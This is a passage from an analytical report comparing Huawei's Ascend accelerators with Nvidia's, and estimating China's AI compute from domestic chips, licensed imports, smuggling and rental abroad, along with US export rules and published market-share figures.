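Memory bandwidth is often a better measure than arithmetic for running models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accelerators with Chinese HBM will have total bandwidth equal to 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, about three times the corresponding percentages for arithmetic.

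By the same conversion, all 1.5 million Ascend chips have a combined memory bandwidth of about 3.9 million TB a second, equal to that of 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's chips have the bandwidth of just over 20 million H100s. Huawei's share would therefore be between 5% and 6% measured by memory bandwidth, compared with just under 4% measured by arithmetic throughput.

The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller because bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so a lag of a few years puts Huawei less far behind. ServerNews reports that Huawei's 960DT will have 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 has 8 TB/s, and its Rubin has 22 TB/s.

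Epoch AI also calculated that a $20,000 950DT and a $40,000 B300 offered the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei now quotes about $37,000 for the 950DT, which at that price offers only about half as much bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300.

### How much transistor density explains

SMIC's N+3 process is about half as dense as N3P, the process TSMC uses to make Nvidia's Rubin. In its teardown of the Kirin 9030, TechInsights found that N+3 was well behind TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

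Density explains less of the gap with the B300, which uses an older, 5 nm-class TSMC process. STEEL Team and colleagues put the density of TSMC's basic 5 nm process at about 138 million transistors per mm², 1.2 times that of N+3. The B300 also has about twice the logic area of the 950. Density and area together account for a factor of 2.4. The gap in 16-bit arithmetic is a factor of 4.1, which leaves a factor of 1.7 to be explained by circuit design, clock speed and power. In 4-bit arithmetic, the remaining factor is 2.8.

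Chips made on two manufacturing processes with equal transistor density can still differ in how much power they need. STEEL Team and colleagues compared the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 with the low-power core in a recent Apple processor. Apple's core was 20% faster at whole-number arithmetic and drew 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Huawei's circuit design accounts for part of this gap, so the comparison overstates the difference between the manufacturing processes.

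SMIC is unlikely to catch up on transistor density this decade. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that a later process, N+5, could reach 164 million transistors per mm² if SMIC moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, may stack two layers of much denser logic. Epoch AI calculates that this design would give Feynman more than 500 million transistors per mm² of footprint, nearly four times the density of an unstacked Ascend on N+4.

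### The argument for quantity

Huawei's answer is to connect more accelerators. Its rotating chairman, Xu, said in September 2025 that the company was relying on clusters of weaker chips to reach similar computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei bets on chip clusters to rival Nvidia* (2025). The argument needs five premises:

1. Developers can divide the work among many accelerators.
2. The network moves data fast enough to keep them from waiting for one another.
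3. Operators can supply the extra power and keep the larger system running despite failures.
4. The software uses about as much of the hardware's peak as Nvidia's does.
5. Huawei can make enough accelerators to outweigh the difference in performance.

The first premise holds for large models, which developers everywhere already train and run on many accelerators. The next three determine how well one system performs, and the fifth determines how much compute the whole country has.

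CloudMatrix 384 is good evidence that the argument can hold for one system. SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators from the generation before the B300. Huawei's system has five times as many accelerators, each about a third as fast, so its total 16-bit performance is nearly twice as high. It also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

### Why the network cannot stay non-blocking

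A non-blocking network lets all accelerators send data at full speed at once, whatever the destination. Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack does this at 900 GB a second per accelerator. CloudMatrix 384 does it at about 400 GB a second, using 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-accelerator system with a similar network in 2022 but dropped it because the optics made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable, according to SemiAnalysis.

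The hardest case for the network is when one half of the system sends all its traffic to the other half. In CloudMatrix, 192 accelerators would send 77 TB a second to the other 192. In the 8,192-accelerator SuperPoD that Huawei planned for the 950, 4,096 accelerators at 1 TB a second each would send about 4,100 TB a second, or 53 times as much.

Switches also have a limited number of ports. With 64-port switches, one layer can connect 64 devices at full speed and two layers can connect 2,048, so 8,192 devices would need three layers. Each layer has to carry the full traffic again and needs its own switches, cables and optics.

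According to Epoch AI, Huawei instead planned a hierarchical network. Sixty-four accelerators share a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. The advertised speed measures how fast each accelerator can send data into the network, but data for a distant accelerator may then queue on shared links. Huawei hasn't published the speed across the middle of the system, so outsiders can't tell how serious the congestion would be.

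*Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) describes the 950 system that Huawei showed in July. That system was the size of one pod, so it provides little evidence of how well eight pods would work together.

Bandwidth drops more steeply outside the rack in Nvidia's systems, from 900 GB a second to 100, but their stronger accelerators can keep more of the heavy communication inside the rack. Huawei's design is better suited to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts. Spreading the experts across hundreds of accelerators leaves each accelerator with less to store, and the messages between accelerators are small.

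### Power and failures

CloudMatrix 384 draws 4.1 times as much power as the Nvidia rack, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. SemiAnalysis does not expect this higher power use to limit China, which since 2011 has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid.

A rough calculation supports this. If the Nvidia rack draws 130 kW, then CloudMatrix uses about 1.4 kW per accelerator. At that rate, 1.5 million accelerators would need about 2 GW. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output with 910Cs would take about 40 GW. Supplying that much power would be a major national project, but China would run out of wafers and memory long before it needed to.

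Newer optics should reduce power use. TechNode reports that the 4,096-accelerator Ascend 960 system replaces 40,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger units placed close to the processors. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts per accelerator.

Failures are a harder problem. Most large training runs are synchronous, so every accelerator has to be working for the run to advance, as *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) explains. Suppose each accelerator fails once every five years and each recovery takes 10 minutes. A cluster of 10,000 B300s would have a failure every 4.4 hours and lose about 4% of its time. Matching its 16-bit performance would take about 41,000 950DTs, which would have a failure every 64 minutes and lose about 16% of their time.

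The same paper proposes keeping several copies of the model on separate groups of accelerators, so that healthy groups can continue while one recovers. This reduces waiting time, but Nvidia's customers can use the same method.

Some faults produce wrong answers without stopping the machine. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to such errors, and Google estimated one every week or two while training Gemini. A cluster with more parts will tend to have more of these errors.

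Huawei says its Ascend 950 cloud service can sustain training for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). There has barely been time to confirm this design claim with a 40-day run, because the service opened to Chinese customers only on September 30.

### Software and utilisation

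Training engineers measure how well they use their hardware with model FLOPs utilisation (MFU):

MFU ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ peak operations per second

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count includes only the parameters used for each token.

Accelerators don't reach their full peak rate in practice, even Nvidia's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% of peak while pretraining on B300s, or 18% after counting slow periods following restarts. Converting Huawei's output to H100e is therefore misleading only if Ascends achieve a smaller share of their peak than Nvidia's accelerators do.

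There is some evidence that Ascend chips achieve a smaller share of their peak rate than Nvidia's do. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, though its peak rate is 79% of the H100's. If every Ascend fell short by the same proportion, Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e would fall to about 670,000. McGuire uses the 60% figure to judge training, but the report of it that Lockwood cites concerns inference, so it may not apply to both.

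*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model. Each 910C processed 6,688 prompt tokens a second and generated 1,943 tokens a second, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. Per unit of peak arithmetic throughput, both rates were higher than published rates for Nvidia's H100 and H800.

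Most of the team worked at Huawei, and they tuned the software closely to one model. Dividing by peak arithmetic also removes the disadvantage of a slower device. Still, the results show that Ascend can avoid low utilisation. When Zuo and colleagues required less than 15 milliseconds between tokens, output fell to 538 tokens a second.

Training has gone less smoothly. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, which blames the difficulty of working with CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software.

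Huawei has trained large models of its own on Ascends, including the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE, but it could design them to suit the hardware. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) explains that Ascends have a lot of arithmetic capacity relative to their memory and network bandwidth, so Huawei simulated different model designs and chose one that balanced the three. DeepSeek's failed run is therefore better evidence about how hard it is for an outside developer to move its work to Ascend than about what the hardware can do.

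Software has improved since. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% relative increase in MFU for another Huawei model. Huawei has announced plans to open-source CANN's operators and other core software, and to give outside developers 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power a year. The 950 adds hardware for CUDA's style of programming, which should make it easier to move code from Nvidia chips.

AI may speed up this work. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes using AI-driven development to build training software for Ascends and H100s. The Ascend versions trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters, which are far too small to test the communication and failure problems of a large cluster.

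Epoch AI thinks the shortage of Nvidia hardware could help Huawei, because Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips will find and fix problems. But these developers still choose Nvidia when they can, and Huawei's software platform, CANN, remains years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

### One job and the national total

CloudMatrix 384 may serve a developer that needs one powerful system well, but each system adds 384 910Cs, or about 300 H100e, to China's total compute, however well Huawei connects the chips. The more than 1,000 systems deployed by September 2026 add up to roughly 300,000 H100e, a little over 1% of Nvidia's output this year.

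A fixed supply of accelerators also makes fewer systems when each system is larger. Even in the high case, McGuire calculates that Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the 8,192-accelerator SuperPoDs by 2027. Nvidia could build almost 300,000 racks.

The argument fails at its fifth premise. Matching Nvidia's 23 million H100e would take about 46 million Ascend 950s. At the running example's yields, SMIC would have to supply about 190,000 wafers a month, nearly ten times China's advanced wafer output at the start of 2026. Even with twice as many good dies per wafer, it would still need to supply about 95,000 a month, not counting memory.

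Better software adds usable compute without any new wafers or HBM. Huawei reports a 35% increase in utilisation for Pangu Pro. If developers could achieve the same increase on every Ascend, they would gain as much usable compute as from 35% more accelerators. The gain would also apply to the hundreds of thousands of Ascends already in Chinese data centres.

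## Foreign compute: licensed, smuggled and rented

Huawei may produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, adding to a supply that came mostly from abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e after the deliveries of 2025, roughly a seventh of what the leading designers had sold worldwide. Domestic suppliers provided about a third of this, or 904,000. Legal imports added 460,000, smuggled devices 452,000, and accelerators rented in other countries 1.03 million. The domestic third also relied partly on foreign parts, because Huawei had built many of its Ascends with TSMC dies and Korean memory.

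ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and again arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts worked separately, but the demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork, so the match supports little more than the order of magnitude. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it is about 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China.

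### Licensed sales: the H20 and the H200

Before the October 2023 rules, Chinese customers legally bought A100s, A800s and H800s totaling about 217,000 H100e. Nvidia then designed a weaker accelerator, the H20, to comply with the new limits. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1.5 million H20s, but each has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic performance, so they total 224,000 H100e.

That conversion understates the H20's value. Its memory delivers 4 TB a second, more than the H100's 3.35, so by bandwidth the 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s. By the same measure, all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 equal 1.15 million H100s. For generating text, the H20 was probably China's largest single source of compute.

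In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20, and shipments stopped. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic, so each counts as one H100e, but it has more and faster memory. The US government agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China, and a January rule in the Federal Register (2026) set the terms. Nvidia could send China at most half as many H200s as it shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers had to screen anyone who used the devices remotely, and an independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States. Sending the devices through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's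 exit* (2026).

Chinese officials were slower to agree. In mid-July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department said that H200 deliveries had begun in very small numbers (Caixin, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, with Beijing deciding on each import separately. Each company's US licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 H200s, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

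Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H20 and H200, to China between August and October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia gave no unit count. Several smuggling cases compiled by Epoch AI imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 per Hopper device. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, or about 100,000 H100e. This estimate is rough because the licensed price may have been different, but it is nearly half of what Huawei makes in an average quarter of 2026.

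It is also hard to reconcile with *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026), which in early September described small shipments on tight terms. Either deliveries grew quickly after that, or many of the H200s went to Chinese companies' data centres outside the mainland.

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China and expected no revenue from them. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia seems to have made this choice itself, since it still had US approval to sell the chips.

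Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive the week before, returned on November 23. He had long argued for selling to China and might have reversed the halt, but it appears to remain in place. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) describes a return to a more restrictive business environment, and neither that report nor the coverage of Huang's Senate testimony on December 3 mentions new shipments. For shipments to restart, Nvidia would need to reverse its decision and Beijing would need to keep approving imports.

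### How many accelerators smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blends two calculations:

1. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI discounts these for false or exaggerated claims, then scales them up on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light. The median is 530,000.
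2. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of devices each one handles, and adds an allowance for buyers who avoid the market. The median is 700,000.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total: a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and a case concerning Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Epoch AI allows that far fewer devices than alleged may have reached China in both. The detection rate matters even more, because Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the result of the first calculation varies eightfold across that range.

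Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated a median of 140,000 devices for 2024. ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e builds on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's second calculation uses much of the CNAS method. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI differ mainly over which devices entered China. Epoch AI assumes more B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100e. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

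Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on smugglers being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the whole difference were smuggling, it would be about 130,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in the alleged cases. That is a fifth to a quarter of the median estimate of smuggled compute, which seems plausible for a single country. Countries' trade records also differ for innocent reasons, so the true amount smuggled could be smaller.

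A newer figure is much higher. According to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If they were all H100s, which draw about 1.3 kW each with their servers, that would be about 1.2 million H100e. If they were all Blackwells, at 1.8 kW each, it would be 2.1 million H100e, more than the top of Epoch AI's range. Devices that arrived in 2026 could account for some of the difference.

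Until December 2026, Nvidia publicly maintained that its most advanced chips were not being smuggled into China. On December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang expressed regret to the Senate Banking Committee and said that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

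The reports of the hearing don't give the number of chips smuggled. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips, but had put the company on a no-sale list after it obstructed some inspections, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating. The allegation is based on Megaspeed having imported about 50,000 more devices than Nvidia could find at its sites. Huang also told senators that new computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, which might account for part of the difference.

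A smuggled accelerator may be worth less to its owner than a licensed one because Nvidia won't service it, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well large clusters of smuggled chips can run without Nvidia's help. Epoch AI estimates that the amount smuggled still tripled, from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the H20 ban gave buyers more reason to look elsewhere. Nvidia's halt in November 2026 could have the same effect.

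### Renting accelerators abroad

US law did not generally prevent a Chinese company from using a B200 in Malaysia, although selling the company that chip in China was illegal. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded in May that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia accelerators in South-East Asia. Chinese cloud companies have been expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Caixin, *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia*, 2026).

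Communication delays probably don't prevent Chinese developers from using this capacity for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk suspects they do. Training slows when accelerators wait for one another, but those accelerators are in the same data centre. An engineer in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a progress report from Johor without slowing the training. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a likelier obstacle, as a reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested.

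Estimates of how much compute China rents are very loose because cloud providers don't publish the figures. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e, and King thinks the lower limit is nearer the truth. The lower limit comes from reported deals. The upper limit is what remained for commercial rent from the roughly 20 million H100e sold between 2022 and 2025, after subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out compute, and capacity reserved for leading US developers.

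ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, also starts from known projects and applies a multiplier for undiscovered ones. Both estimates may include accelerators that were not yet installed. For example, ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s (90,000 H100e) in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the plan.

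### The US rule of November 19, 2026

The United States restricted this trade by regulating the hardware, through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the government has considered public comments. The BIS rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced accelerators if the exporter or other party making the transfer knows that a data centre will use them to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

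"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones, as Morrison Foerster explain. At about 15,830 TPP per H100, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

It takes only about 220 B300s to reach the same total, counting their 4-bit performance. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would exceed the threshold more than a hundred times over. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

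A developer could still do useful work below it. Training a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 30% of their peak 16-bit rate, 758 H100s would need just under six months. That is too slow for a company competing at the frontier, but fast enough to train a capable smaller model.

Data centres that served these customers before the rule have 90 days to get a licence, until February 17, 2027. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see on shopping and social media sites.

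The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with US headquarters are exempt if monthly reports are filed. The licence requirement for these countries could reduce smuggling as well as rental. The same rule cut most Chinese designers off from advanced foundries abroad.

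### How much rented capacity the rule could remove

BIS did not estimate how much compute the rule affects, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out. If nearly all overseas rentals exceed the threshold and BIS refuses most licences, Chinese developers could lose most of the 670,000 to 1 million H100e they are thought to rent.

The first sign that the rule is having an effect is the $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that SemiAnalysis has tracked as delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Assuming a price of $2 per H100-hour and contracts of three to five years, that would pay for the capacity of 140,000 to 240,000 H100s. Much of that capacity may never have been running, and the delayed contracts may resume once the data centres have licences.

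Chinese companies anticipated the restriction. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) cites three unnamed people who said some were trying to reserve overseas capacity a week before the rule appeared. Reserving early helped them little, because the 90-day deadline applies even to services already running.

Enforcement is more doubtful, partly because regulators may not know how much compute US cloud companies provide to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk asked the four largest companies for this figure and got no answer, and King knows of no provider that gives it to the US government. The rule requires data centres to investigate their customers' owners, but a customer may be reselling the compute to someone else. The recommender exemption creates a similar problem, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a cluster is being used to recommend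 videos or to train a language model.

The rule's stated sanction is to restrict what a data centre can buy later, so an operator can keep running the accelerators it already owns. This should deter operators that want Nvidia's next generation, but may not deter those with no plans to expand. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

Data centres inside the United States may fall outside the rule. BIS describes it as covering overseas data centres, and it applies when someone exports or transfers hardware. An American cloud company that buys accelerators and runs them domestically doesn't appear to do either. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably rent some compute in the United States already, though these companies seem to prefer third countries, where US authorities can see less. A bill to extend export controls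 to remote access has passed the House but not the Senate, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

The rule's effect will depend largely on how strictly the government is willing to apply it. Commerce says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which BIS has to enforce. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Because licences are decided case by case, the administration could relax the rule during trade talks without amending it.

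SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may move training back to China and keep running finished models abroad. The threshold would encourage this, because a company can spread users across many small, unlinked data centres more easily than it can spread a training run. The accelerators in China would then have to do more of the training, which needs the largest clusters.

The table compares the routes. The sizes are estimates of the stock at the end of 2025, except for the H200 sales.

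| Route | Size in H100e | Reliability of the estimate | Who controls the route | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed accelerators | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | Fair: company reports, but real performance is uncertain | Chinese designers and their suppliers of dies and memory | Growing |
| Licensed imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | Good: mostly from sellers' accounts | Washington, Beijing and Nvidia | Installed and running |
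| Licensed H200s, August–October 2026 | About 100,000 | Fair: known revenue, assumed price | Washington, Beijing and Nvidia | Halted by Nvidia |
| Smuggled accelerators | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Poor: the undetected share is a guess | Intermediaries, limited by enforcement in the US and South-East Asia | Continuing, at an unknown rate |
| Capacity rented abroad | 670,000 to 1 million, possibly 1.8 million | Poor: providers publish nothing | Data-centre operators and US licensing officials | Existing services need licences by February 17, 2027 |

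## Market share and what it does not measure

Headlines about Huawei and Nvidia usually measure progress by domestic share, the fraction of accelerators sold in China that Chinese firms supply. This share has risen quickly since 2024. It can rise because Chinese firms sell more or because foreign firms sell less, but only higher Chinese sales add to China's compute.

### Units, revenue and compute

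Analysts can calculate the share from units, revenue or compute. Suppose a country buys 100 accelerators a year. A foreign one costs $30,000 and provides 4 units of compute, while a domestic one costs $15,000 and provides 1. Buyers then replace 40 of the foreign accelerators with domestic ones:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign accelerators | 80 | 40 |
| Domestic accelerators | 20 | 60 |
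| Domestic share of units | 20% | 60% |
| Domestic share of revenue | 11% | 43% |
| Domestic share of compute | 6% | 27% |
| Total compute bought | 340 | 220 |

All three shares are correct. The country gets 35% less compute from the same number of accelerators. The unit share is the highest because it counts a weak device the same as a strong one. The revenue share is higher than the compute share because the domestic device costs more per unit of compute.

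Huawei's chips also cost more per unit of compute in China than Nvidia's B300. A 950PR costs about 80,000 yuan ($12,000), or roughly $26,000 per H100e. A 950DT costs $37,000, or about $71,000 per H100e, while a B300 costs $40,000, or about $17,000 per H100e. Huawei's share of revenue therefore tends to overstate its share of compute.

Revenue is also hard to measure for chips that a company designs for its own use. Alibaba can install T-Head accelerators in its own data centres without selling them. A unit count can include these chips, but a revenue estimate has to assume a price for them.

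### What belongs in the denominator

The share also depends on what it is a share of. On ChinaTalk's estimates for the end of 2025, Chinese designers had supplied 904,000 H100e. That is:

- 66% of the total, if it includes only domestic accelerators and legal imports
- 50%, if it also includes smuggled accelerators
- 32%, if it also includes capacity rented abroad

With Epoch AI's higher median for smuggling, the second figure falls to 45%.

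Published market shares almost always cover a single year's sales inside China, so they leave out accelerators installed in earlier years and capacity that Chinese developers rent abroad. An estimate of what those developers can train should include all the compute they can use. Rented capacity doesn't belong in an estimate of Chinese chip designers' revenue, because Huawei can't sell an accelerator for a rack that a Malaysian company has already filled with Nvidia's. Published shares also count Huawei's Ascend accelerators with foreign dies and memory as domestic.

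### The published figures

The most widely quoted market share figures come from Bernstein, an investment research firm. For 2024, it estimated that Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market, Huawei 23% and Nvidia's American rival AMD 5%, according to Nikkei Asia. For 2026, it projects about 50% for Huawei and 8% for Nvidia.

Bernstein has lowered its estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share of China's AI chip market. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported a share of 54%, along with a projection of 12% for AMD in 2026. Six months later, ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) cited a Bernstein estimate of about 40%, roughly equal to Huawei's share, and the same 8% projection for Nvidia in 2026.

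IDC measures market share by units shipped. For 2025 it counted about 4 million accelerator cards, 2.2 million of them from Nvidia, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. For the first half of 2026, it counted 678,000 units from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Among other Chinese designers, T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. AMD and smaller Chinese firms presumably made up the remaining 19%, so the domestic share was between 47% and 66%. That range is consistent with the headline of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

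In June, TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers would have 21% of the AI server market in 2026, Chinese chip suppliers 56%, and chips designed by internet companies for themselves 23%, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. In August, TrendForce (2026) forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of a narrower market, "high-end" AI chips. In December 2025, it had forecast only about half, Tom's Hardware reported.

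| Period | Source of the figure | Measure | Nvidia | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Bernstein | AI chip market | 66% | Huawei 23% |
| 2025 | Bernstein | AI chip market | 54%, later about 40% | Huawei about 40% |
| 2025 | IDC | Units | 55% | 41% |
| 2025 | TrendForce | AI servers | 34% with other foreign firms | 66% |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | Units | 34% | 47–66%, Huawei 28% |
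| 2026 | Bernstein, projection | AI chip market | 8% | Huawei about 50% |
| 2026 | TrendForce, June forecast | AI servers | 21% with other foreign firms | 79% |
| 2026 | TrendForce, August forecast | High-end AI chips | – | Nearly 90% |

In May 2026, Huang put Nvidia's share in China even lower, at zero. Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, but IDC counted 678,000.

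Bernstein's 8% is probably so far below IDC's 34% because the two firms are counting different things. Measuring revenue rather than units can't explain Bernstein's lower figure, because Nvidia's leading accelerators cost more than most of Huawei's, which should make Nvidia's revenue share higher than its unit share. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC doesn't say which products make up the 34%, or whether they include the B200 and B300. The products counted might be smuggled devices, distributors' old stock or cheaper cards that need no licence.

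IDC's earlier figures imply that Nvidia shipped about a million accelerators to China in the second half of 2025, when H20 sales had not resumed. Huang's figure of zero therefore seems to cover Nvidia's own official sales, while IDC's 34% seems to cover a wider range of hardware. Bernstein's 8% was a forecast made before Nvidia's licensed sales in the autumn.

### Self-sufficiency forecasts

A self-sufficiency ratio is domestic output divided by domestic demand. When supply is short, the ratio is lower than domestic producers' share of sales, because demand includes accelerators that customers want but can't get.

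Bernstein's forecasts show how much Chinese firms' market share could differ from China's self-sufficiency. Bernstein forecast that Nvidia would have 8% of 2026 sales and AMD 12%, which would leave about 80% to Chinese firms. But *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) reports that Bernstein expected a self-sufficiency ratio of only 55% in 2027, up from 17% in 2023. The forecasts may come from different dates, and Park's account is not very reliable, since it gives what seems to be Nvidia's 2025 share as its 2024 share. Still, Aigazine cites Bernstein figures that imply a similar ratio, with $39 billion of local production in a $69 billion market in 2027, or 57%.

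The same figures can be used to estimate unmet demand. If Huawei's expected $12 billion of revenue is half of all sales in 2026, total sales are about $24 billion. Aigazine puts the market at $37 billion in 2025, and steady growth to $69 billion in 2027 would make it about $50 billion in 2026. If those market figures measure demand, Huawei could have half of sales while meeting about a quarter of demand. This estimate is rough because it combines a company forecast with second-hand figures from a bank.

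Morgan Stanley expects Chinese firms to supply about 86% of a $67 billion market in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. That market is slightly smaller than the one Bernstein forecast for 2027. A higher market share can therefore come from a lower estimate of demand as well as from more output. An 86% share would be worth $58 billion, nearly three times the $21 billion Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to earn in 2026.

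Park also reports that Bernstein expected domestic supply to exceed demand by 2028. Huawei's Xu Zhijun expects Chinese supply to catch up only around 2029 or later. According to Yicai Global's *China's AI Capex to Reach USD547 Billion by 2030* (2026), Bernstein's newest report, released on December 7, 2026, describes domestic semiconductor supply as the main bottleneck for China's AI expansion, ahead of funding and electricity.

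### How share can rise while supply falls

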